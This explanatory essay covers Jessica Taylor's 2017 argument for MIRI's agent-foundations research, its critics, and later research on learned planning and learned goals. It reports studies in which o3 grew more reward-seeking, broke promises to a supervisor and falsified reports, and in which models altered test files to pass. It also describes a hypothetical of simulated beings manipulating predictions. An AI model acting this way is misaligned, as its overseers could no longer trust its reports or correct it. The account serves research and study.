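# Jessica Taylor's 2017 case for MIRI's highly reliable agent design research

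## What highly reliable agent design was, and the doubts about it by early 2017

Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is research towards a complete and principled account of how an agent, meaning any system that pursues goals, should reason and decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hoped such an account would let people build very capable AI systems that they had good reason to trust. Few researchers outside MIRI joined in. Machine learning was advancing quickly without such a theory, but in early 2017 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, posted a five-step argument for working on one. Later that year Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, published a critique of the research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that MIRI has since moved away from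 HRAD, having grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for several years mostly wrote and spoke about the problems of AI safety. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. Two of its researchers, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, wrote the research programme. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) named three challenges, which were to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specify goals that are actually beneficial, and ensure that the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes. Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) covers only the first challenge, whatever the goals are. It took up most of the agenda because it offered the most questions that researchers could start on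 immediately.

To explain why theoretical work is needed before the systems exist, Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a genetic algorithm tasked with designing an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. They conclude that testing a powerful system cannot by itself justify confidence in how it will behave elsewhere. Its designers also need to know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system solves it.

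Soares and Fallenstein's example of this kind of knowledge is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the endings. Nobody can build that tree, but the idea explains why practical shortcuts work. They wanted the equivalent for general intelligence.

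### The four topics

The topic of realistic world-models starts from two existing ideals, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff set out in 1964, is an idealised method of prediction. It considers every computer program that could be generating the observations and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It discards programs that get an observation wrong and combines the weighted predictions of the rest. No computer can run the method, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever produce an output. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the method to choosing actions. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all computable environments with the same preference for short programs.

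Both ideals place the agent outside the world, interacting with it only through inputs and outputs. A real AI system is a physical part of the world it is trying to predict, and someone can unplug it. Soares and Fallenstein left open which hypotheses such an agent should consider and what should replace the preference for short programs. They also raised a problem about goals. Programmers might ask a system for as much diamond as possible and define diamond by its arrangement of atoms. If the system's model of the world then comes to use quantum physics, the goal has no meaning until something locates "atoms" in the new model.

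Decision theory is the study of which action is best, and the agenda's example is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed. It defects because that earns it 2 more points if the copy cooperates and 1 more if the copy defects. The copy does the same, so each gets 1 point when both could have had 3. The players cannot physically affect each other, but their moves are logically guaranteed to match. A better theory would have to define what "would" happen if a deterministic program did something it does not do. It would also have to handle near-copies, such as an opponent that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

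Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could in principle work out but has not. For example, one in ten seems right as the probability that some uncomputed digit of pi is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow that answer, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. By 2014, attempts to fix this had run into hard limits. Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive set of starting probabilities for logical sentences, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski had then proved that no computable procedure can even approximate them.

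Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict anything smarter than oneself. An AI system that designs a more capable successor faces this difficulty, because if it could compute everything the successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore needs a more general reason to trust the successor. The natural argument, that the successor reasons the same way and that this reasoning is sound, fails in formal logic because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot be used to prove that a successor relying on the same system reasons soundly.

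It was less clear how answers to these puzzles would make a real AI system safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found the mechanism vague and distinguished four arguments that people had made for the research. The most modest is that it yields some useful insights along the way. A stronger one is that people must become less confused about agency before they can align anything. The other two require a precise theory. In one, the theory must be good enough to build at least one advanced system that its makers understand. In the other, it must predict any advanced system, including those that come out of opaque training. Rice and Manheim compare this difference to the one between "there exists" and "for all" in logic. An objection to the "for all" version may not apply to the "there exists" version, which helps explain why the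 disputes about HRAD were so hard to settle.

Taylor's argument also relies on the idea of a pivotal act, an action with a large enough effect on the world to decide whether advanced AI turns out well. One strategy discussed around MIRI at the time was to build the least capable AI system that could stabilise the strategic situation, giving people more time to decide what to do next. Thinking in terms of pivotal acts focuses attention on the first systems capable of one, and on how those systems reason.

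### The 2016 review

The Open Philanthropy Project had been talking with MIRI for years. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, later the funder's executive director, begins by telling MIRI's staff that he, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt often agreed among themselves that MIRI's strategy was bad. He also admits that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

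In 2016 Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all in HRAD. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with how a system can reason about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Amodei, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Paul Christiano. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were the outside reviewers. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, above all its relevance to safer AI. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

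Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in a theorem prover, which its outside reviewer admired. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisors judged the five pieces together to be about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

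The advisors generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That scenario is now much harder to dismiss, because ten of those years have passed and developers still generally train advanced systems with deep learning, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes.

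Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal. Its staff held their view of the agenda's relevance tentatively, partly because Christiano, who had thought about such questions longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. They also credited MIRI with early and detailed writing on how to give AI systems the right values, and with bringing people into the field. Open Philanthropy gave part of the money in recognition of the time that MIRI's senior staff had put into the review.

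MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more back-and-forth than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the reviews are weak evidence against the work, but outsiders also have few ways to detect a lack of progress. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the method it used. In a reply that MIRI (2016) published on 6 September, Soares, by then its executive director, called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, though he thought some of the disagreements would take a longer conversation to resolve. He wrote that the reviews had mostly matched his predictions, which he had made with low confidence.

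His main counterpoint was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Roughly, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against its odds while risking only a limited amount. Two of the papers that reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to this result. No outside reviewer had seen it because MIRI had not yet written it up, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, from a presentation. A month later, Soares counted it as serious progress on two, perhaps three, of the five large problems he most wanted solved. The result is a fair answer to the charge of slow progress but a much weaker answer to doubts about relevance, since a reader can accept every theorem about logical induction and still not see how it would make a trained neural network safe.

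### Taylor's position

Taylor was an unusual person to take up the question of relevance. She had co-written the logical induction paper and one of the two papers that the reviewers had marked down. She was also the only MIRI staff member whom Open Philanthropy credited with hands-on machine learning experience, and since 2016 she had led a newer MIRI research programme separate from HRAD.

Researchers in that programme assume that advanced systems will resemble the machine learning of the time, and they study how to keep such systems in line with their operators' intentions. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) list eight topics. One is how a system can notice that its training data leave a question open. They illustrate it with a familiar parable about an army's neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but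 had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Other topics include limiting side effects and building systems that stop once they have done a task well enough. A researcher can work on any of these without a general theory of reasoning.

Before writing about HRAD, Taylor posted a companion piece on a long-running dispute between MIRI and Christiano, who was at OpenAI by early 2017. The dispute was over whether safety researchers should learn to align "messy" AI or develop "principled" AI. Messy AI comes from gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks) or brute-force search, while principled AI is built on theories like probability theory. Taylor used "the MIRI view" to mean the view of Soares, Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. She described the intuitions behind each side and checked with Soares that those on MIRI's side resembled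 his own.

MIRI's main argument is that things which look messy often have simple principles behind them, and that people find these principles by asking what algorithm would produce the puzzle. Mainstream AI research tends to skip that step. A developer who trains a neural network to predict mathematical facts has moved the problem of logical uncertainty inside the network without solving it. Another argument concerns trust. People can explain why a program acts as it does when it approximates an ideal method they understand, as a chess program approximates a full search of the game. Taylor wrote that without such an explanation, it would be strange to feel sure that the system is aligned.

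Christiano's side argues that safety researchers are a small share of the field and should not expect to out-invent the rest of it, so they should look for ways to turn whatever methods work into equally powerful aligned systems. Christiano also expects a technical problem to yield either a solution or a clear reason why none exists, which would help persuade others to coordinate. A third argument is that good reasoning may just be messy, as biology is. Taylor took the success of deep learning as evidence that learning is usually the most effective way for AI systems to acquire good rules of reasoning.

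She found all of these at least somewhat compelling, but she tentatively leaned towards Christiano on the main point. She remained somewhat optimistic about converting arbitrary AI capabilities into aligned ones and was pessimistic about the alternatives. She also suspected that a system serving people's narrower, everyday wishes could avoid two central problems in the HRAD agenda, decision theory and locating goals in a world-model. However, she sided with MIRI's approach on how an AI system can learn rules of judgement that hold up on tasks where nobody can quickly check the answer. She thought this question needed theory, and that Christiano mostly agreed.

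Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory Soares and Fallenstein had drawn on, replied that he was more pessimistic than either camp. He argued that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so nobody should expect a proof that they cannot. But he thought they would take more resources to design, maintain and secure, for many messy reasons. Christiano answered that he wanted something narrower than such a proof would rule out, namely a recipe, for each line of AI research, for an aligned version whose overhead grows more slowly than the research effort itself. He conceded that one of his own test cases, a translation system that optimises against a model of human judgement, might make his most ambitious goal impossible.

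MIRI's newsletter of 16 February 2017 linked to both of Taylor's posts and presented the one on HRAD as the follow-up. The HRAD post came from a conversation with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and another with Soares, and Taylor offered it as a clarification of her own understanding of why MIRI did this research.

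## Taylor's argument: where an AI system's reasoning takes place

Taylor starts by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning in an AI system. Top-level reasoning works in a way the system's designers understand, for example by running a search algorithm they wrote. The top level can also produce subsystem reasoning, which the designers do not, by default, understand as an algorithm. The usual example is the reasoning inside a trained neural network. The designers know how they trained the network, but not what procedure it follows when it picks an answer.

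Taylor's four examples include AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its top level consists of gradient descent, games against itself and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game and spends most effort on the promising ones. Its subsystem is the policy network that suggests moves, which she thought might be predicting the consequences of moves in some way. In deep Q-learning, a network learns to estimate the future score that each action will lead to. The designers understand the learning rule and the random exploration, but not how the network arrives at its estimates. Designers could also produce a video-game player by genetic selection, keeping the candidate policies that scored best on training games and combining them into new ones. They would understand the selection but not the policies.

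Another example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that weighs every computable hypothesis. The weighing is the top level, and the hypotheses are the subsystems. Some hypotheses are programs that simulate universes, and with unlimited computation some of those universes would contain intelligent beings. Christiano argued in 2016 that such beings might work out that someone was using their universe to make predictions, and try to influence that person. They would predict accurately at first so that their hypothesis wasn't discarded. Then, when an important decision depended on the method, they could make a false prediction that served their own ends.

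No one could detect the manipulators from past data, because their program and an honest one would have made the same predictions until then. The programs' relative weight would depend only on their lengths. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so if the manipulators' program were ten bits shorter, it would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the honest one. Christiano thinks it might be shorter because an honest program must specify where in its universe the observations come from, whereas the beings can work out for themselves which observations are worth predicting. Taylor expected the beings to reason with something like the theories that MIRI was still looking for.

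Taylor did not think anything similar happened in AlphaGo, because tree search and self-play explained most of its performance. She expected subsystems to take over in Solomonoff induction and genetic selection only with enough computation. AlphaGo's network has a fixed size and receives only Go positions, so it is unlikely to contain a reasoner with plans about anything else.

The language-model agents of 2026 are harder to classify. Developers train a network to predict text, train it further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and then run it in a loop that gives it tools and feeds its output back to it. An agent might write that it will reproduce a bug, find the change that caused it and run the tests again. Anyone can read this plan, but the developers cannot state the procedure that led the network to write it, as they could for a move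 in tree search, where the choice follows from counts and scores they can inspect. By Taylor's definition, the planning is therefore subsystem reasoning, even if the written plan describes it accurately.

The written plan is still useful because people can change what the agent does next by editing it. In Taylor's examples, people understood the algorithms whose steps they could follow. A written plan lets people follow the steps without understanding the algorithm, and neither of Taylor's two categories is specifically for that case.

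### The five steps

Taylor used "good consequentialist reasoning" to mean general skill at predicting the results of actions and planning by them, at least at the human level. She gave four marks of it. People can make medium-term predictions about complex systems that contain other people, carry out plans that take months or years, pursue stand-ins for long-term success such as skills or money, and reason about how to write a computer program. She judged that the AI systems of 2017 were not capable of such reasoning. Her argument about the systems to come had five steps:

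1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will reason well about consequences in this sense.
2. The default development path will not put such reasoning at the top level.
3. On that path, therefore, the first systems capable of pivotal acts will have it in their subsystems only.
4. Consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem will probably come with a goal that is in some sense random, and that conflicts with human interests.
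5. The default path will therefore lead to systems with the wrong goals, and so to catastrophe.

Taylor did not claim that HRAD would solve the whole alignment problem, since designers would still have to direct good top-level reasoning towards the right objective.

In a comment, Cotton-Barratt said he was most convinced by step 3, followed by 5, 4 and 2, and most sceptical of step 1.

He accepted step 3 as a logical consequence of steps 1 and 2, but it follows only if good reasoning must happen either at the top level or in a subsystem. A system can reason well as a whole even when no single part does. AlphaGo's strength, for example, comes from a search that uses a network's suggestions. An agent might similarly combine a network with written notes, software tools and people who check its work. Step 4 is then harder to apply, because it gives a goal to the subsystem that does the reasoning,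 and here several parts share the reasoning.

### How general the reasoning must be

Cotton-Barratt doubted step 1 because the first systems capable of pivotal acts might reason about consequences only within certain domains. AlphaGo, for example, in some sense reasons about the consequences of moves but has no conception of consequences in the physical world. He still worried that some domains might be general enough for a misbehaving system to cause large problems, but he thought the scope of a system's domains deserved attention. Taylor was also somewhat sceptical of step 1. She usually thought of it in terms of competition, asking how much of an edge general consequentialist reasoning gives an AI project and how much of an edge safe projects will have over unsafe ones, perhaps because they have more resources. Cotton-Barratt liked that framing.

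Another commenter asked what step 1 contributes, since the rest of the argument seemed to hold even for a system whose reasoning was "bad", for example because it was limited to one domain or easy to exploit. The commenter also doubted that the AI had to be consequentialist. People and AI would probably carry out the first pivotal act together, choosing it for its consequences. The commenter suggested that perhaps the argument should treat them as one system, with "top-level" meaning something like transparent to the people in it.

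The point about bad reasoning is right for steps 2 to 4, since a poor planner can also have a goal that nobody chose. It is not enough for step 5, because people have a better chance of noticing and stopping a system that plans badly. The argument also changes if people count as part of the system. When a company's staff direct a group of AI agents, much of the goal-setting is visible, and the danger comes from the planning that the staff hand over to the agents and cannot follow. The share of planning they hand over can grow gradually, without any one AI system becoming capable of a pivotal act by itself.

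AI systems have made the clearest progress on programming, one of Taylor's four marks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

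Even a very long time horizon would not mean that an AI system could carry out a plan over months. METR explains that the measure describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI system can act by itself. The tasks used to measure it are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas a plan that takes a year usually depends on other people and on goals that change. The human times come from skilled professionals who knew little about the particular project beforehand, so someone already familiar with it would often be faster.

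Models do less well where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings suggest that models can be much better at programming than at the other things on Taylor's list, although neither task tests predictions about human affairs or the patient pursuit of money and skills.

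Cotton-Barratt's picture of specialised systems like AlphaGo now looks less likely, since the leading systems are general models that people use for many kinds of work. Later evidence gives more support to his interest in scope. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A system might therefore become capable of a pivotal act in cybersecurity, for example, while remaining poor at some of what Taylor had in mind.

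### Planning that networks learn

Neither Cotton-Barratt nor Taylor had a firm view on step 2. Another commenter was quite confident that subsystems would become smarter than the top level, because networks would learn how to learn, and expected the result to be "a pile of hacks" with no simple, complete description. Someone else asked for concrete examples, including toy examples of failure, and the reply pointed to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. Researchers have since found planning inside real networks, including some closely related to AlphaGo's.

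Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. They examined the policy network without the search, so that it produced each move in a single pass. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They then replaced the network's internal values at one square with values from a slightly altered position, to see how much that square mattered to the network's choice of move.

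The network's choice of first move depended heavily on the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply. Disturbing that square in one of the network's middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among squares with no special role averaged 0.55. A simple classifier could also predict the later move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. The result applies to hard puzzles, not to all of chess, and it was weaker on puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

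Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found more planning in the same engine. Its network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that habits the network learned in training can override the look-ahead, so finding a planner inside a network does not show that the planner determines what the network does. The look-ahead still supports Taylor's guess that AlphaGo's network might be predicting the consequences of moves.

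Leela's designers gave it a search algorithm outside the network, but the agent that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* had no such algorithm and no built-in model of its world. It played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid and a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the agent's internal values where it would walk and which way it would push each box. The plans they recovered grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

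To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered its internal values to represent the long route. When they changed the agent's planned path for itself, it solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. When they changed its planned path for a box, it did so in 56% to 81%. Random alterations of similar size led it to take the long route in 4% to 34%. The search algorithm arose from ordinary training on the default path, without anyone writing it.

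The evidence from language models concerns much shorter plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model has not yet written. Of the models they examined internally, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when "accountant" was coming. It did worse here when they switched off the internal features that represented the coming word. When completing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

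A model can do such tasks without planning. Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme and then builds the line towards it, but *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the smaller Gemma-2-2B solves the same rhyming task by improvising. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about a future word that is merely present in a network from information that drives its output. Being able to read a future word from a model's internal values therefore does not show that the model is planning.

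None of these networks comes close to Taylor's standard of good consequentialist reasoning, but step 2 looks right for language-model agents. When she wrote, she thought that top-level algorithms explained most of the consequentialist reasoning in AI systems. But developers of language-model agents mainly understand the training method and the loop around the network, and neither has to contain a planner. The Sokoban result shows why "by default" matters in her definition, since researchers worked out roughly what algorithm that agent had learned, though nobody has done the same for an agent that spends hours on a software project.

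### Whether learned goals are random

Cotton-Barratt was unsure about step 4. His first intuition was that selection would constrain a subsystem's goal, in many cases towards something reasonable, but the Solomonoff example surprised him and made him less sure. Taylor replied that selection does not constrain the goal much, because a system with almost any final goal can benefit from a high score if the score keeps it in use. She was still uncertain, and thought it plausible though unlikely that a goal would match the task if, for example, an agent's reproduction depended directly on its performance.

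In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested one way in which a learned goal could differ from the intended one. They asked whether a model tries to satisfy its developers and users or the grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. The same behaviour usually satisfies both, so a model's ordinary behaviour doesn't show which one it is trying to satisfy. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and the developers preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the model is trying to satisfy the grader, the two copies should behave differently, each using the style it believes the grader rewards.

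They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more strongly. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and developers. The researchers therefore doubted that later versions had simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

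In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed the same pattern.

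Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by altering the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 after this training. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

These results fit neither side of the 2017 exchange neatly. The tendency that grew in o3 followed the signal that training rewarded, so it was not random, much as Cotton-Barratt's first intuition would suggest. But it was not what the developers wanted either. Højmark and colleagues also recall a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin its trainers rewarded it for. There too, training constrained the goal but did not make it the intended one. Step 4 would be easier to defend as the narrower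 claim that learned goals can differ from intended ones in ways that good performance hides.

The point Taylor made in reply to Cotton-Barratt remains unsettled, however. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or only to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. The method cannot distinguish these motives and counts both as reward-seeking. If the approval is only a means, the final goal could still be as arbitrary as Taylor feared. The o3 evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training method extensively to get reliable results, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret.

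### From wrong goals to catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt pointed out that step 5 begins with "therefore" but adds a new assumption. The earlier steps lead to the conclusion that the systems will have the wrong goals, and step 5 assumes that this will cause a catastrophe. He thought a catastrophe was quite likely with extremely powerful systems and less likely with systems of modest power. Taylor answered that she meant "capable of pivotal acts" to imply extreme power.

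He saw some merit in this but raised two further doubts. Acts that stabilise the world might become possible before acts that destroy it, so the first system able to stabilise the world might not be able to cause a catastrophe. There might also never be a single AI system capable of a pivotal act, though many systems could be capable of one if they acted together. If each had a different wrong goal, catastrophe would not necessarily follow, but he was still uncomfortable with the prospect.

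Taylor agreed that a collection of systems makes the argument messier. She wrote that the idea of a pivotal act mostly makes sense if one AI project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. One of her main concerns about a world where progress is spread across many projects was that AI systems with their own goals would find a way to cooperate with each other.

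## Four responses to the argument, and the search for a simple core of good reasoning

Taylor saw four ways to avoid the catastrophe at the end of her argument, and HRAD is only one of them. Each denies or works around a different part of the argument.

People could reject step 1 and carry out a pivotal act with AI systems that do not reason well about consequences, using them as tools and doing that reasoning themselves. Taylor mainly worried that people with limited tools might achieve much less than an AI system that plans for itself with the same amount of computing. Their approach might take a lot of human labour, and people probably plan less well than a superintelligent system. She hoped that general consequentialist reasoning might not matter much for the tasks people want done, or that global coordination might make the inefficiency less of a handicap. The first hope looks weaker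 now for software, where METR has measured rapid growth in the tasks that AI agents can complete. As the agents improve, developers who do the planning themselves give up more.

Another possibility is that step 2 is wrong and top-level reasoning will stay dominant without special effort. Taylor doubted this because nobody had a theory of good reasoning even in principle, and theory usually lags behind practice. Still, researchers might get by with a tacit understanding. Monte Carlo tree search already handles a small part of logical uncertainty without a formal theory, since it estimates the values of positions that a program could in principle work out exactly. MIRI had a strong intuition that this would not continue, though Taylor was somewhat confused about the details. Language-model agents support that intuition so far.

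Christiano responds by accepting that the good reasoning may end up in a subsystem and trying to align the messy system anyway, which would prevent the mismatch of goals in step 4. Taylor also leaned toward this approach. She thought that if it failed, the reason would probably be that finding one good AI system is far easier than turning any unaligned system into an aligned one that can compete with it. She expected researchers to learn something useful from running into this problem, but she also saw the problem as a reason to pursue other approaches in parallel.

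Researchers who pursue HRAD accept the argument about the default path and seek an alternative. They would find a simple core of good reasoning, meaning a short set of underlying principles, and ensure that people develop AI on that basis. Taylor conceded that nobody had cleanly argued for MIRI's particular topics as the way to find this core. Someone could instead study, for example, how to train reinforcement learners that build a model of their world. She thought the focus on problems like decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. A reader can therefore accept all five steps, and even that a core exists, and still have no reason to prefer MIRI's agenda.

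A simple core of good reasoning would not supply a goal, so Taylor thought designers would need research on avoiding side effects and reward gaming whichever path they took. She also considered systems built for limited tasks, which might require less of the theory. With these systems, designers could perhaps avoid some problems in decision theory and keep the subsystems too small to develop good consequentialist reasoning of their own.

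### What the core is for

Taylor and Soares discussed the core in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Good reasoning is simple in this sense if a short program could capture it, however hard that program is to find. Taylor had described MIRI's intuition as the belief that a small core exists, that theory can discover it and that it is important for AI capabilities. Soares commented that this was not quite his view, and their exchange separates three claims:

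- A highly capable AI system must contain the core somewhere.
- Designers must understand the core before they can build a highly capable system.
- Designers who understand the core are better able to build systems whose important reasoning happens in parts they can inspect.

Taylor had meant only that capable systems must contain the core. Soares found this plausible for designs within human reach, but he was not very confident of it and did not rest his argument on it. He expected that people could build systems capable enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage without understanding the core, and that these systems would be much harder to align. If understanding were necessary, he would be less worried "by a decent margin", presumably because nobody could then build a dangerous system without first learning much of what they would need to make it safe. He argued instead that understanding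 helps designers put the reasoning in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes".

The success of deep learning is strong evidence that designers can build capable systems without understanding the core of good reasoning, as Soares expected. His claim about transparency may still be true, but it is now harder to act on. Developers who can get capable systems from opaque training have little commercial reason to wait for a theory, unless they care enough about safety to accept a delay or the transparent design would perform about as well.

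MIRI's strategy at the time was to influence the choice of methods early. It wanted a trustworthy AI project with a large lead to build the minimal stabilising system, and to know what problem each part of it was working on. It expected that most approaches to general AI could not be aligned afterwards without delays of several years, so leading researchers would have to steer towards understandable designs beforehand. MIRI's theoretical work was meant to make this easier. On this plan, theory could matter in a field dominated by machine learning only if it changed how the leading developers did machine learning.

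Theory could also help by analogy. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning and alignment, gives Q-learning as an example. The original algorithm has proven guarantees but is impractical for large problems. Deep Q-learning follows the same design and is practical, but has no known guarantee of the same kind. Researchers might similarly prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and then argue, partly from experiments, that a practical one resembles it closely enough. Yet deep Q-learning is also one of Taylor's examples of subsystem reasoning, so such an analogy could miss the problem that worried her.

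### The case against a core

The commenter who expected subsystems to be "a pile of hacks" thought the subsystems would win by being much better at making rapid improvements to AI algorithms, not by stumbling on a simple core of good reasoning. In the commenter's view, they might even change themselves so carelessly that they stopped working.

In a later discussion, a commenter supported the same view with matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. More complicated methods reduce this to about *n*²·⁸, and still more complicated ones to about *n*²·⁴. The commenter concluded that "algorithms don't get simpler as they get better". Another replied that a simple procedure can sometimes discover the complicated solutions. Deep learning fits this reply well, since a short training program produces a network with billions of adjustable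 numbers. But Soares needed a short account of how the network reasons, and the training program only gives a short account of how it learned.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named one side of the disagreement "realism about rationality". He explained it by comparing momentum, which physicists can define in a precise equation, with evolutionary fitness, which biologists cannot define this way because it depends on an organism's whole body, genes and environment. Realists expect reasoning to be more like momentum. Ngo thought it was more like fitness, because intelligence is messy in people, animals and neural networks.

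Abram Demski, then at MIRI, replied that his case for the research did not depend on realism about rationality, and that he did not believe there was one true decision theory. He thought rationality was probably closer to biological fitness, but that biologists had still needed the theory of evolution. He worked on agent foundations, the wider field that includes HRAD, because he was confused about agency and thought AI safety looked fairly hopeless while people were so confused.

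Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought it mattered most how much people could build on such a theory. Engineers build complicated things in layers. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python can ignore the machine code underneath, because the lower layers almost always work. A less precise theory can guide people on matters directly related to it, such as why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but its errors build up as they add layers. *Something like realism about rationality*, on Issa Rice's wiki, divides Shah's case into three premises. They are that imprecise theories rarely support anything two or more levels above them, that real general AI systems are at least that far from MIRI's theories, and that those theories will always be imprecise. Shah held this view with weak confidence.

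Demski answered that confidence in a system's safety can come from an argument with only a few assumptions, each very likely true. People who design secure computer systems don't usually need an exact model of their attackers. Shah replied that the assumptions would have to be about the AI system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory could not make anyone confident in them. He was more hopeful about imprecise ideas in machine learning safety because they apply directly to existing systems.

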